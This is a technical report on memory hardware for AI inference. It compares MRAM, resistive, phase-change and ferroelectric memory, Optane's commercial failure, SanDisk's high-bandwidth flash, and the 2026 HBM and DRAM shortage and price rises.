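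Data in an accelerator's on-chip buffers is short-lived. *Designing Efficient and High-performance AI Accelerators with Customized STT-MRAM* (2021) simulated an accelerator with its main SRAM buffer replaced by STT-MRAM. With 16-bit numbers and a batch of 16 inputs, no data had to survive longer than 1.5 seconds, and for most models the longest time was under half a second. With 8-bit numbers, the longest time fell to milliseconds. The models of 2021 were small, and weights that stay on the chip for weeks would need either longer retention or regular rewriting. But ordinary buffers clearly don't need ten-year retention, which takes more current to write.

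### A cell as small as SRAM

Xiang and colleagues also studied how small a spin-orbit cell can be. They simulated 2 KB arrays for a 7 nm process, using electrical models fitted to measured or simulated components. In the usual two-transistor design, a wire has to run from the top of the junction down to the read transistor, and the space it needs makes the cell larger.

The proposed design puts the read switch above the junction, among the chip's wiring layers, which makes the cell 10 to 40% smaller. The smallest version uses a diode as the switch and takes up about 0.02 µm², slightly less than a 3 nm SRAM cell. Reading through the diode takes about 1.5 nanoseconds but uses up to five times the read energy of the two-transistor design. If the switch is a thin-film transistor instead, a read takes 3 to 5 nanoseconds.

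Spin-orbit MRAM would only match the density of the best SRAM. Its advantage would be cost, because a manufacturer could make the memory die in an older, cheaper process and bond it to a processor made in a newer one.

MRAM's other attraction is that its cells don't leak power as SRAM cells do, although the circuits around them still leak. *Let2Gain* (2026) simulates a multi-die accelerator in which accesses to the smallest caches and leakage from the larger ones together make up 49 to 78% of inference energy. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), also a simulation, finds that larger SRAM buffers waste more energy through leakage than they save by speeding up the work. *Kelle* (2025) reports that doubling a small device's SRAM from 4 to 8 MB makes it 1.27 times as fast but raises power by 29% and chip area by 26%.

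### What researchers have built

Liu and colleagues fabricated a 4-kilobit array on TSMC's 300 mm wafers. Each junction is an ellipse of 75 by 230 nanometres, so the junction alone covers about two-thirds the area of a 3 nm SRAM cell. A write with a 10-nanosecond pulse took 0.35 picojoules on average. The devices also switched with 2-nanosecond pulses and showed no wear after more than 10¹² writes.

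The team measured a Δ of 152, far more than any application needs. A version built for retention of seconds could have smaller junctions.

Fast writes are less predictable. With 10-nanosecond pulses, raising the voltage by 0.05 V took a device from never switching to always switching. With pulses of 2 to 3 nanoseconds, the same change took an increase of about 0.5 V. Reliable fast writes therefore need a higher voltage. This may explain why the university's announcement of the published study, *Could This Memory Tech Reduce AI's Energy Demands?* (Levy, 2026), gives 2 pJ for a 2-nanosecond write, about six times the earlier figure.

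TSMC, the Taiwanese institute ITRI and two universities developed a larger, 64-kilobit array. Mertens (2025), in *Researchers from TSMC, ITRI, Stanford and YMCT developed a 64-kilobit SOT-MRAM*, reports switching in 1 nanosecond, retention of more than ten years and a TMR of 146%. Tungsten separates spins well in only one crystal form, and the heat of making a chip's wiring tends to turn it into another. The team's main achievement was to keep the useful form stable for 10 hours at 400 °C by inserting thin layers of cobalt. This stability makes the memory easier to combine with ordinary logic.

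Endurance is still uncertain. Converge Digest reports 7 trillion cycles for an earlier TSMC and ITRI device that wrote in 0.4 nanoseconds. *Unveiling the endurance limit of SOT-MRAM with CoFeB/MgO/CoFeB junctions* found that real spin-orbit cells fail, though in theory they should last indefinitely.

A memory cell that can endure 10¹² writes can be written about 6,300 times per second for five years, or once every 160 microseconds. That is plenty for model weights and KV caches. A buffer that the chip overwrites every microsecond would need to endure about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ writes over the same period, so the smallest and busiest memories will probably remain SRAM.

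### Computing inside the array

Liu and colleagues designed their array for doing arithmetic where the weights are stored. In such a crossbar array, each junction's conductance G (the inverse of its resistance) represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages V to the rows, and the currents from all the junctions in a column add up in a shared wire:

I_j = Σ_i G_ij × V_i

This is one entry of a matrix-vector product. The array produces all the entries at once and never has to move the weights.

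The sum is analogue, so any variation among the junctions changes the result. Across 100 devices, resistance in each state varied by about 10%. Each junction also has only two states, so the team used two junctions per weight to represent −1, 0 or 1.

They then used these measurements to simulate a small image-recognition network, LeNet-5, classifying handwritten digits. The array itself never ran the network, so the accuracy figures are predictions. The network reached 99.2% accuracy at full precision and 98.2% with three-valued weights on ideal hardware. With the measured variation, average accuracy fell to 88%. Adding noise during training, so that the network learned to tolerate it, recovered up to 6 percentage points.

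Digit recognition is also one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, so losing several points on it is a bad sign for language models. The arrays are also tiny. *An Event-Driven Spiking Compute-In-Memory Macro based on SOT-MRAM* (2025) presents a 28 nm design of 128 × 128 cells with two junctions each. Storing a trillion 4-bit weights would take more than 100 million such arrays, each with circuits to convert its signals. Levy's article accordingly describes uses in sensors and robots, such as a robotic hand that pulls away from heat without relying on a data centre.

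### Microsoft's managed-retention memory

*Managed-Retention Memory* (Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2025) applies the retention trade-off to the much larger memory now built from HBM. Engineers usually divide memory into DRAM, which loses its data within a fraction of a second, and storage, which keeps data for a decade. The Microsoft team argues that AI inference needs something in between that keeps data for hours or days.

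Their case rests on how inference uses memory. During decode, reads outnumber writes by more than 1,000 to 1, because each token adds only one new entry to the KV cache. The reads are long, sequential and known in advance. Operators therefore have little need for HBM's ability to write as fast as it reads or to jump to any address, but they pay for both. Losing data is also tolerable, because storage holds another copy of the weights and the model can recompute a cache.

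A memory designed for this job could give up long retention and fast writes to get better read bandwidth, energy use and capacity. Software would track when each block of data expires, and rewrite it, move it or discard it. HBM would still hold activations and other data that changes constantly.

Cells would still have to survive enough writes. Replacing the weights every hour for five years takes about 44,000 writes per cell, and replacing them every second takes 160 million. For KV caches, a rough estimate comes from the GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6, which writes about 126 GB of cache per second at 400,000 output tokens per second and eight input tokens for each output token. If those writes are spread evenly over the 12.9 TB of HBM left after loading the weights, each cell is overwritten about every 100 seconds, or 1.5 million times in five years. Flash would wear out long before 1.5 million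 writes, but good MRAM would not.

Legtchenko and colleagues similarly find that existing resistive, phase-change and magnetic memory products don't meet the endurance requirements, but that the underlying technologies could meet them if designers gave up ten-year data retention. They did not build a device or choose a technology, so their proposal has no measured bandwidth or cost.

For MRAM, density is a bigger problem than endurance. The cells in the table take up ten or more times the area of a DRAM cell, and HBM is already short of capacity. The proposal also includes memory that sets the retention time separately for each write. MRAM doesn't suit this well, because the size and material of the free layer largely fix the barrier during manufacturing. A designer could instead build regions with different barriers. *Memory as a Temporal Resource* (2026) cites a 2011 design for an STT cache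 with several retention levels.

### Where MRAM is sold today

Most MRAM is in microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances, industrial equipment and cars. It replaces the embedded flash that stores their programs, because flash becomes too expensive to build into chips below about 28 nm. Renesas offers 22 nm microcontrollers with up to 1 MB of MRAM, and NXP has announced a 16 nm microcontroller with MRAM for cars. All About Circuits' *MRAM Basics* lists firmware updates and data logging among the uses.

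AI chips for small devices are starting to use MRAM too. According to Semicon Leaders Asia's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve 8nm eMRAM Edge AI SoC Tape-Out* (2026), two companies have completed the design of such a chip for Samsung's 8 nm process with embedded MRAM. This process is only one or two generations behind those used for current accelerators, but the capacities of embedded MRAM are much further behind.

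Everspin, which makes stand-alone MRAM chips, had revenue of $55 million in 2025. Its 1-gigabit chip holds 128 MB, so matching the HBM capacity of one H100 would take more than 600 of them. Spin-orbit memory is at an earlier stage. Peng cites an 8-megabit chip from Truth Memory, made on a 110 nm process, as the world's first of its kind. It holds 1 MB, a fiftieth of the capacity of the H100's main on-chip cache.

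Everspin is trying to enter the server market and has agreed with MaxLinear to evaluate MRAM in AI servers, according to StorageNewsletter's *Everspin Technologies and MaxLinear Collaborate to Advance Memory Efficiency in AI Servers* (2026). ServerNews' *Everspin и JEDEC разрабатывают стандарт для MRAM, чтобы сделать её массовой* (2026) reports that Everspin has also started work on a standard that would let ordinary low-power DRAM controllers use MRAM. Both efforts concern memory around the accelerator, where MRAM would compete with DRAM and flash on price.

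### Resistive, phase-change and ferroelectric memory

Resistive memory stores a bit by forming or breaking a conducting path through an insulator, usually an oxide. A cell can have several resistance levels, which is useful for computing inside the array, but the levels are hard to control. Liu and colleagues use a variation of 23% for one resistive memory, compared with 10% for their MRAM.

Resistive memory has nevertheless got further than MRAM with language models. *A 14.08-to-135.69Token/s ReRAM-on-Logic Stacked Outlier-Free Large-Language-Model Accelerator* (2026) reports measurements on a 55 nm chip with 8 MB of resistive memory stacked on the logic. Its bandwidth is 25.6 GB/s, about 1/130 of an H100's. Peddie (*TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, 2026) describes a newer design that does arithmetic inside resistive cells and holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. A trillion-parameter model would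 need more than 15,000 of these chips to hold its weights.

Phase-change memory uses a short pulse of heat to switch a material between a disordered state with high resistance and a crystalline one with low resistance. Heating the material makes writes take a lot of energy, and the resistance drifts over time. Intel sold phase-change memory for servers as Optane but has discontinued it. *Monatomic phase change memory* (2019) points out that phase-change memory used like DRAM only needs to retain data for less than a second, so the argument for giving up long retention predates Microsoft's proposal.

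Ferroelectric memory stores a bit in the position of atoms in a crystal, which an electric field can shift. Shifting them takes little energy, but repeated switching wears out the material. *Chinese scientists achieve 10 billion writing cycles* (Cawley, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in endurance. Ten billion writes over five years averages 63 per second, which is enough for weights and caches but far too few for a busy on-chip buffer.

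MRAM's best competitor for on-chip use may be DRAM that stores charge without a separate capacitor. Manufacturers can stack one type, the gain cell, in the wiring layers above a processor. Downing (2026) reports in *Gelsinger-backed Nagare Labs’ capacitorless Z2RAM promises SRAM speed with DRAM density* that another type, from the start-up Nagare Labs, kept its data for over 300 seconds at 85 °C. The other figures for this cell are projections. If a charge-based cell can hold data for minutes, being non-volatile is not much of an advantage for MRAM in a buffer.

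### What denser on-chip memory could add

Lee and colleagues simulated GPUs with much larger caches made of gain cells. Their results give an idea of what any dense on-chip memory could save, though they don't apply directly to MRAM.

In a simulation of Llama 3.1 70B on two A100s, increasing each GPU's cache from 40 MB to 1 GB cut HBM traffic by up to 95%. For an input of 16,000 tokens, it cut the energy used in prefill by 44%. For a 405-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs resembling the B200, increasing the cache from 128 MB to 4 GB cut energy use by at most 24%. Larger batches reduced the savings because arithmetic then used most of the energy.

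Reading from a larger cache takes more energy because the wires are longer. At 7 nm, reading one bit takes 0.5 pJ from 40 MB of SRAM and 2.8 pJ from 1 GB. HBM takes about 6 pJ per bit, so a large SRAM cache would lose much of its energy advantage. Stacked gain cells take 1.1 pJ per bit at 1 GB. MRAM would need to use similarly little energy for a whole access at gigabyte scale, but none of these studies has measured this.

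The simulation matches the A100's published die area to within 7%, but Lee and colleagues do not test the energy savings it predicts on hardware. One of them, Shimeng Yu, co-founded Nagare Labs and so has an interest in dense on-chip memory. If the 24% saving is right, a data centre limited by how much power its chips draw could do at most 1.3 times as much prefill. Prefill is mostly compute-bound, so an individual request would not get much faster.

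Decode could gain more when there are few users. If each of the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack had 4 GB of on-chip memory, all used for weights, the rack could hold 288 GB of Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights on chip. Reading the remaining weights from HBM for 1,000 output tokens would take 368 milliseconds, instead of 868 for the full set. In the ideal calculation for chunked prefill, a batch of 200 users would take about 470 milliseconds instead of 970. Fixed delays would make the real gain smaller. Above about 870 users, arithmetic is the limit, and the extra memory would not raise output.

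An MRAM layer could come close to this size. The GPU's two dies cover at most about 1,700 mm². On Cerebras' wafer, SRAM and its surrounding circuits take up about three times the area of the bare cells. With the same overhead, a layer of 0.02 µm² MRAM cells above the two dies would hold about 3.4 GB. A layer of 3 nm SRAM would hold nearly as much, so MRAM's advantage would have to be lower cost and leakage.

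Chips that keep the whole model on the die would benefit more from denser memory. If Cerebras could double each wafer's memory to 88 GB, twelve wafers would have 556 GB left after loading a trillion 4-bit weights, instead of 28 GB. They could then hold the caches of about 120 users with 128,000 tokens of text each, instead of six. But a spin-orbit cell that only matches SRAM's density would not double capacity in the same area, so Cerebras would need several layers of memory or a much smaller cell.

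MRAM is unlikely to add much to data-centre computing power before 2030. TSMC and ITRI announced their joint programme in 2022. The 64-kilobit array of 2025 holds 8 KB, about 6,000 times less than the H100's main cache. Manufacturers would still have to build much larger arrays, show that billions of cells work reliably at high temperature and persuade a chip designer to depend on them. STT-MRAM is already in production, but it is slower and wears out sooner.

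Small devices could benefit earlier because their models are small enough to fit on the chip. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, a billion-parameter model takes up about 486 MB in 4-bit format, and keeping all of it on the chip reduces decode energy by 75 to 80%. But they consider more than 256 MB of on-chip memory too large for near-term designs, even for small devices.

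## 3D XPoint and high-bandwidth flash: two attempts at larger memory

MRAM chips still hold too little data to serve as main memory, but another non-volatile memory, 3D XPoint, did reach servers. Intel and Micron announced it in July 2015. Intel sold it under the name Optane from 2017 and gave up the business in 2022. It was slower and cheaper than DRAM, but faster and more expensive than flash. High-bandwidth flash (HBF), which SanDisk and SK Hynix are developing, would fill a similar gap between HBM and flash drives.

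### What Intel and Micron promised and what Intel sold

3D XPoint is a type of phase-change memory. Its cells sit where two sets of perpendicular wires cross, and each cell has a thin switching layer instead of a transistor, which saves area. The chip can access small amounts of data at a time. Intel and Micron said it was up to 1,000 times faster than flash, would survive up to 1,000 times as many writes and was ten times as dense as DRAM.

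Intel's first 3D XPoint server drive, released in 2017, held 375 GB and completed a read in about 10 microseconds. Good flash drives took around 100. Much of the remaining delay came from the controller, the connection to the processor and the operating system. Intel rated the drive for 30 complete overwrites per day, compared with 3 to 10 for durable flash drives.

In 2019, Intel put 3D XPoint on modules of up to 512 GB that fit into the same slots as DRAM. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that a random read took about 300 nanoseconds, three times as long as from DRAM. One module could read 6.6 GB/s and write 2.3 GB/s, while a DRAM module of the time peaked at about 21 GB/s.

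The modules came much closer to the promised endurance. Intel rated the 256 GB version for about 360 petabytes of writes over five years, equivalent to writing continuously at 2.3 GB/s. That is 1.4 million writes per cell, hundreds of times what ordinary flash can withstand.

### Why Optane lost money

Micron announced in March 2021 that it would stop developing 3D XPoint and sell the Utah factory that made it. Unused capacity there was costing Micron more than $400 million a year. Texas Instruments bought the factory for $900 million, and Micron booked a $435 million loss on the assets. Intel followed in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory from Optane, its line of 3D XPoint products.

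Software was one obstacle, but it can't be the main explanation for the poor sales. Existing programs could use the modules unchanged if the server's DRAM acted as a cache in front of them, but the modules then did not keep data after a power cut. To benefit from non-volatility, programmers had to rewrite their software, and the modules worked only with certain Intel processors. The drives needed no new software, yet they also failed to sell in large numbers. At its launch price of $1,520, the 375 GB drive cost about $4 per GB, several times as much as flash.

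The manufacturing method kept 3D XPoint expensive. The first generation had two layers of cells and the second had four, and each extra layer required repeating some of the most expensive steps. Flash makers etch holes through a whole stack of layers at once, which let them go from 32 layers in 2015 to 176 by the end of 2020. Low sales raised 3D XPoint's cost per chip further, because a factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full.

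DRAM prices also fell by more than half between their 2018 peak and the end of 2019. Optane modules sold for roughly half the price of DRAM per GB, so a buyer who had considered Optane to save money could then get faster memory for about the same price. High cost and falling DRAM prices therefore seem to explain most of the failure, with software limiting sales in the few uses where non-volatility was valuable.

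### How flash can be as fast as HBM

A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated layer that traps electrons. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and stays in place for years without power. To write or erase the cell, the chip uses a high voltage to force electrons through the insulation, which damages the insulation slightly each time.

Reading flash does little damage but is slow, because the cells form long strings and the chip has to detect a weak current through a whole string. The chip therefore reads many strings at once, as a page. It can write only to empty pages, and it can erase pages only in large blocks.

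HBF gets its bandwidth by reading many pages in parallel. Each die has several planes, which are sections that can each read a page at the same time. TrendForce describes SanDisk's approach as dividing the flash into many small arrays that operate simultaneously. Manufacturers then stack the dies as in HBM. The read bandwidth of a stack is

bandwidth = dies × planes per die × page size ÷ read time

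*Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) assumes 16 dies, 25 planes per die, pages of 4,096 bytes and a read time of 1 microsecond. These figures give a read bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s, SanDisk's target for the first generation.

Existing flash is much slower. According to the same study, 16 dies of the fastest products deliver 87 GB/s (Samsung's Z-NAND) or 262 GB/s (Kioxia's XL-Flash), so SanDisk needs a 6- to 19-fold improvement. In the study's conservative case, with 16 planes and a read time of 3 microseconds, a stack would reach only 350 GB/s.

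Writing a page takes far longer than reading one. *Beyond Capacity* (2026) gives a typical write time of 100 microseconds and a read time of 1 to 30 microseconds. At that write time, the 400 planes of a stack could together write about 16 GB/s, a hundredth of the target read speed.

### Ten times the capacity at the same bandwidth

Ma and Patterson compare one HBF stack with one HBM4 stack as follows. They describe the figures as rough.

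| | HBF | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Read latency | microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Data per read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Power | up to 80 W | 40 W |
| Write endurance | low | high |

The HBM4 in the table runs below the standard's full speed. Nvidia announced 22 TB/s per GPU for Rubin in January 2026, which would be 2.75 TB/s for each of the GPU's eight stacks, about 1.7 times as much as the HBF stack. The shipped chip runs at 19.2 TB/s, or 2.4 TB/s per stack, about 1.5 times as much as the HBF stack. HBF's power use is also uncertain. SanDisk says it closely matches HBM4's, according to StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* (2026), while Ma and Patterson allow for up to twice as much, which would be up to 640 watts for eight stacks instead of 320.

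Model weights suit this kind of memory because they don't change while the model is serving users and the chip reads them in long runs. Kimi K2.6 has 384 experts in nearly every layer. Each expert takes up roughly 20 MB in 4-bit format, or about 5,000 pages, so reading whole pages fetches almost no unneeded data.

In a dense model, the chip can also hide the latency by requesting weights early. A mixture-of-experts model chooses new experts in each layer, so the chip can't request them as far ahead. If each of Kimi K2.6's 61 layers has to wait for one read, a latency of 1 microsecond adds 0.06 milliseconds per token, which hardly matters. A latency of 30 microseconds adds 1.8 milliseconds and limits a single user to about 550 tokens per second, unless the chip can predict which experts it will need.

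The bigger limit is that HBF adds capacity without adding bandwidth. Reading all 48 GB of the HBM4 stack takes 29 milliseconds, while reading all 512 GB of the HBF stack takes 313 milliseconds. A dense model that filled the HBF could produce only about three tokens per second for each user. HBF is therefore useful mainly for data that the chip needs close by but reads only in part at each step, such as the experts of a very large model with few users.

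### How quickly a stack wears out

Ordinary flash that stores three bits per cell typically survives a few thousand writes, and flash that stores one bit per cell can survive up to about 100,000. The table is based on the assumption that each HBF cell survives 10,000 writes and that writes are spread evenly, so a 512 GB stack can take 5.1 petabytes of writes in total.

| Use of one stack | Data written | Lifetime |
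|---|---|---|
| Replacing the weights daily | 512 GB per day | 27 years |
| Replacing the weights hourly | 512 GB per hour | 14 months |
| KV cache of one GPU in *FlashAccel* | 27 TB per day | 190 days |
| KV cache of one GPU in a busy GB200 rack | 1.75 GB/s | 34 days |
| Writing at 16 GB/s without pause | 16 GB/s | 3.7 days |
| Writing at 100 GB/s without pause | 100 GB/s | 14 hours |

Wear does not prevent HBF from storing weights, but Ma and Patterson rule it out for KV caches because they change with every query or token. They suggest using it for slowly changing context, such as a database of code that a coding model uses.

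The 14-hour figure is an extreme case, because 100 GB/s is about six times what one HBF stack could write at 100 microseconds per page. A GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6 writes 126 GB/s of cache, or 1.75 GB/s for each of its 72 GPUs, as in the table, if it runs at full load and reuses no earlier caches.

*FlashAccel* (2026) argues for keeping caches in flash, which it says newer attention methods make feasible. It calculates that each GPU writes 22.7 TB of cache per day if it does prefill and 26.9 TB (about 0.3 GB/s) if it does decode. With seven HBF stacks and one HBM stack per GPU, the flash would last 3.6 years at the decode rate, but eight months at the rate of the busy GB200 rack.

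*FlashAccel* also notes that giving up long retention can extend endurance by up to 50 times. A worn flash cell loses its charge sooner, but may still hold it long enough for a cache that won't be needed a week later. Even a tenth of that gain would let seven stacks last more than three years at the GB200 rack's rate. Endurance alone may therefore not rule out using the flash for caches. This depends on how far the gain applies to SanDisk's new dies, which nobody outside the company has tested.

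There are other reasons to doubt the idea. Kimi K2.6's 8-bit cache grows by only 576 bytes per token in each layer, so the system has to collect data from about seven tokens in HBM or SRAM before it can fill a page. If it later discards only some of the pages in a block, the flash has to copy the rest elsewhere before erasing the block, which causes extra wear.

In *HBF Sucks?*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied a related use, moving caches to flash in case they can be reused, as in Mooncake, the serving system behind Moonshot's Kimi models. They argue that HBF has to speed up reads that users are waiting for, get enough useful reads out of each write, and sustain its bandwidth without overheating or wearing out. Mooncake-style storage failed on all three counts. They still think a different design could succeed, and published their simulator so that others could look for one.

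### Where the extra capacity would help

Moving weights to flash would help small systems more than large ones. In a server with eight H100s, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 of the 640 GB of HBM, so moving them to flash would free most of the memory for caches. In a Rubin rack with 20.7 TB, the same weights take up only 2.4% of the memory. Large racks would therefore gain little from storing weights in HBF unless models became much larger. They could use HBF to add capacity for caches instead, but that could wear the flash out.

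Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a comparison by OXMIQ Labs, which designs GPUs. OXMIQ modelled racks of 72 GPUs running Kimi K2 in 4-bit format, with equal cost and power.

| Memory in the rack | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| HBM only | 20.7 TB | 1,584 TB/s |
| HBM and HBF | 89.3 TB | 279–1,418 TB/s |
| HBF only | 294.9 TB | 922 TB/s |

If the GPUs use only HBF, each can hold its own copy of the model, so a rack holds 72 copies. OXMIQ gives the HBM rack nine copies, one for every eight GPUs. But two Rubin GPUs together have 576 GB of HBM, enough for the 500 GB of weights, so memory capacity alone doesn't explain why OXMIQ uses eight.

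More copies also don't mean more output. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so a GPU with its own copy must read about 500 GB at each step. At its share of the HBF rack's bandwidth, this takes 39 milliseconds and limits each user to 26 tokens per second. Eight HBM GPUs that share a copy can read it in 2.8 milliseconds. With the same number of users per copy, the HBM rack produces 1.7 times as many tokens in total. OXMIQ's HBM figure corresponds to the announced 22 TB/s per GPU. At Rubin's shipped speed, the HBM rack would produce 1.5 times as many. The HBF rack could match the HBM rack's output only by serving larger batches, which its capacity allows if the flash can tolerate the cache writes.

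In the mixed rack, bandwidth depends on how well the software divides the data. If most reads come from flash, it can fall to 18% of the HBM rack's bandwidth. OXMIQ concludes that HBF cannot replace HBM for the vast majority of workloads but could add a level of memory for large amounts of rarely used data.

SanDisk's own results are more favourable. StorageReview reports internal tests in which four GPUs with HBF produced as many tokens as eight with HBM. In a simulation of reading the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, HBF came within 2.2% of HBM with unlimited capacity. These results are harder to check than OXMIQ's, which also come from a model, because SanDisk's chart has no numbers for tokens per second and the chips are unreleased.

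### The state of development in late 2026

SanDisk presented HBF in early 2025, and SK Hynix later joined the project. In August 2026, the two companies published the first open specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. Google and Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips, joined the consortium while the specification was being written. StorageReview's *High Bandwidth Flash Gets Its First Open Spec* describes stacks of 8 or 16 dies that connect to the accelerator through UCIe, an existing standard for linking dies in a package.

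The specification has three speed grades. According to Tom's Hardware, the lowest has a capacity of 256 GB and a bandwidth of 384 GB/s per stack. The middle one has 512 GB and 1,536 GB/s, close to the stack in Ma and Patterson's comparison. The highest doubles the bandwidth to 3,072 GB/s. It is unclear when memory of that speed will be available.

SanDisk also showed investors its first HBF die in August, after tape-out, the stage when a company sends a finished design for manufacture. The dies still have to reach their target speed, come out of the factory with few defects, and work in stacks of up to 16. After that come tests of heat and endurance, and tests in customers' systems.

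SanDisk originally planned samples for the second half of 2026 and the first AI devices with HBF for early 2027. It now expects samples in 2027. Customer tests take several quarters, so large numbers of accelerators with HBF are unlikely before 2028. SanDisk says major cloud and AI companies contributed to the design, and Google's participation suggests real interest, but their involvement doesn't commit them to buying it. David Patterson, who recommended HBF in his paper with Ma, has since joined the consortium's advisory group.

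Manufacturing is also a problem, because SanDisk has no wafer factory of its own and makes its flash in a joint venture with the Japanese company Kioxia. ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде* (2026) reports that Kioxia has not joined the HBF consortium and favours fast flash that uses a different connection. SanDisk is working with suppliers on a pilot line, probably in Japan, with commercial production planned for 2027.

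### Which of Optane's problems could return

HBF has a larger price advantage over HBM than Optane had over DRAM. *HBF could cut AI memory costs but squeeze NAND supply* (Wang, 2026) estimates that HBF costs about a tenth as much per GB to make as HBM4, so a 512 GB stack would cost about as much to make as a 48 GB stack of HBM4. HBM's cost per GB would have to fall by about 90% to match HBF's, whereas Optane lost its advantage when DRAM prices halved. But if the stacks cost the same, HBF costs about 1.3 times as much per GB/s as HBM4 running at the full speed of the HBM4 standard, so falling HBM prices could still make HBF less competitive where bandwidth is the limit.

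Software should be less of an obstacle for HBF than it was for Optane, which needed changes in many different programs. A few companies write most of the software that serves large models, and they could begin by moving only the weights to HBF. Any chip designer can also use HBF because its specification is open, while Optane modules depended on Intel's processors.

HBF requires a bigger hardware commitment than Optane did, though. A customer could put Optane modules into a server's memory slots and remove them later, but an accelerator's designer has to choose HBF years before the product ships. Each HBF stack also usually takes the place of an HBM stack. If the flash wears out early, the owner may have to replace a GPU package that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

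Low volume could hurt HBF as it did Optane. HBF uses ordinary flash cells, so its makers benefit from decades of experience and don't need to perfect a new material. But the dies are special, and Wang reports that HBF could take up far more wafer capacity than conventional flash. That capacity is already in demand. According to *闪迪电话会*, 赵's account of SanDisk's October 2026 earnings call, long-term contracts already cover about half of the company's 2027 supply and two-thirds of its 2028 supply. SanDisk's gross margin on what it sells now is 85%, so it would give up a lot of profit for each wafer it moved to HBF.

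## The memory shortage of 2026 and the reduced Rubin Ultra

Like SanDisk, SK Hynix has sold much of its output in advance. Contracts with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the company expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). HBM became so scarce in 2026 that Nvidia reportedly tested versions of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, with a fifth to a quarter of the memory it had announced.

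### How HBM takes wafers from ordinary DRAM

Memory makers can make HBM and ordinary DRAM in the same factories, but they get far fewer bits of HBM from each wafer. The vias and extra wiring take up space, so an HBM die is larger than an ordinary die of the same capacity. A stack that fails during assembly also wastes all the good dies in it. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, and that the ratio will be higher for HBM4. The usual range for HBM is three to four times as many wafers per bit.

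At that ratio, the 288 GB in one Rubin GPU takes as much wafer area as 860 to 1,150 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 GB each. If a manufacturer moves a tenth of its ordinary DRAM wafers to HBM, it makes 10% fewer bits of ordinary DRAM, and the HBM it gains replaces only 2.5 to 3.3% of the original bits. Demand for AI chips can therefore make memory scarce for phones and laptops even if the factories run at full capacity.

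The price of HBM also depends on the price of ordinary DRAM. HBM has to sell for three to four times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. Ordinary DRAM would match that revenue per wafer at $0.75 to $1.83 per gigabit, and it could match the profit at a lower price because it doesn't need stacking. When ordinary DRAM gets more expensive, HBM buyers have to pay more too, or manufacturers will use the wafers for ordinary DRAM instead.

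### Why new factories take years

A manufacturer has to build a clean room, install the machines and adjust hundreds of process steps until most dies work. HBM also needs stacking lines and has to pass customers' tests. SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build its M15X factory and expects it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. It chose the site of its larger Yongin complex in 2019 and began building the first factory there in 2025. The first phase is due to begin full operation in 2027.

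SK Hynix doesn't seem to be short of money. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), or 80% of revenue. According to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026), the company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, less than half of its third-quarter profit. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and the lithography machines those lines need.

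Caution may be slowing the expansion too. Memory makers have lost a lot of money in past gluts, and SK Hynix says it will adjust the size and timing of its investment as conditions change. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *SK海力士:明年將迎史上最嚴重記憶晶片短缺* (2026) reports that the South Korean government plans with Samsung and SK Hynix to double the country's memory capacity in five years. Capacity would then grow only about 15% per year, though denser dies would make the number of bits grow faster. For several years, much of the growth in HBM will have to come from wafers that would otherwise have gone to phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

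### Prices in 2026

The market research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier. Shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. Part of the increase comes from a shift towards more expensive products, but most of it must come from higher prices for the same products.

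Prices were still rising at the end of the year, though more slowly. In November, TrendForce, which tracks memory prices, forecast the following changes for ordinary DRAM.

| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10 to 15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | +5 to 10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | +3 to 8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0 to +5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0 to +5% |

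If this is right, prices at the end of 2027 will be 8 to 31% higher than at the end of 2026. Samsung may be raising its prices faster. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026), a December news item, describes a fourth quarterly increase in a row, with HBM and server memory rising most.

The largest buyers don't always pay these prices. SK Hynix's long-term contracts typically run for five years and keep the price within an agreed range. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) summarises TrendForce's finding that such contracts kept some sellers' server memory prices from rising as much as the market. Buyers without contracts are worse off. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. Total output can hardly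 fall that far while factories are expanding, so the figure probably describes the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

Manufacturers are moving their best production lines to server DRAM, which limits the output of GDDR7 graphics memory, a cheaper alternative to HBM. Chip designers therefore can't avoid the shortage by switching to GDDR7.

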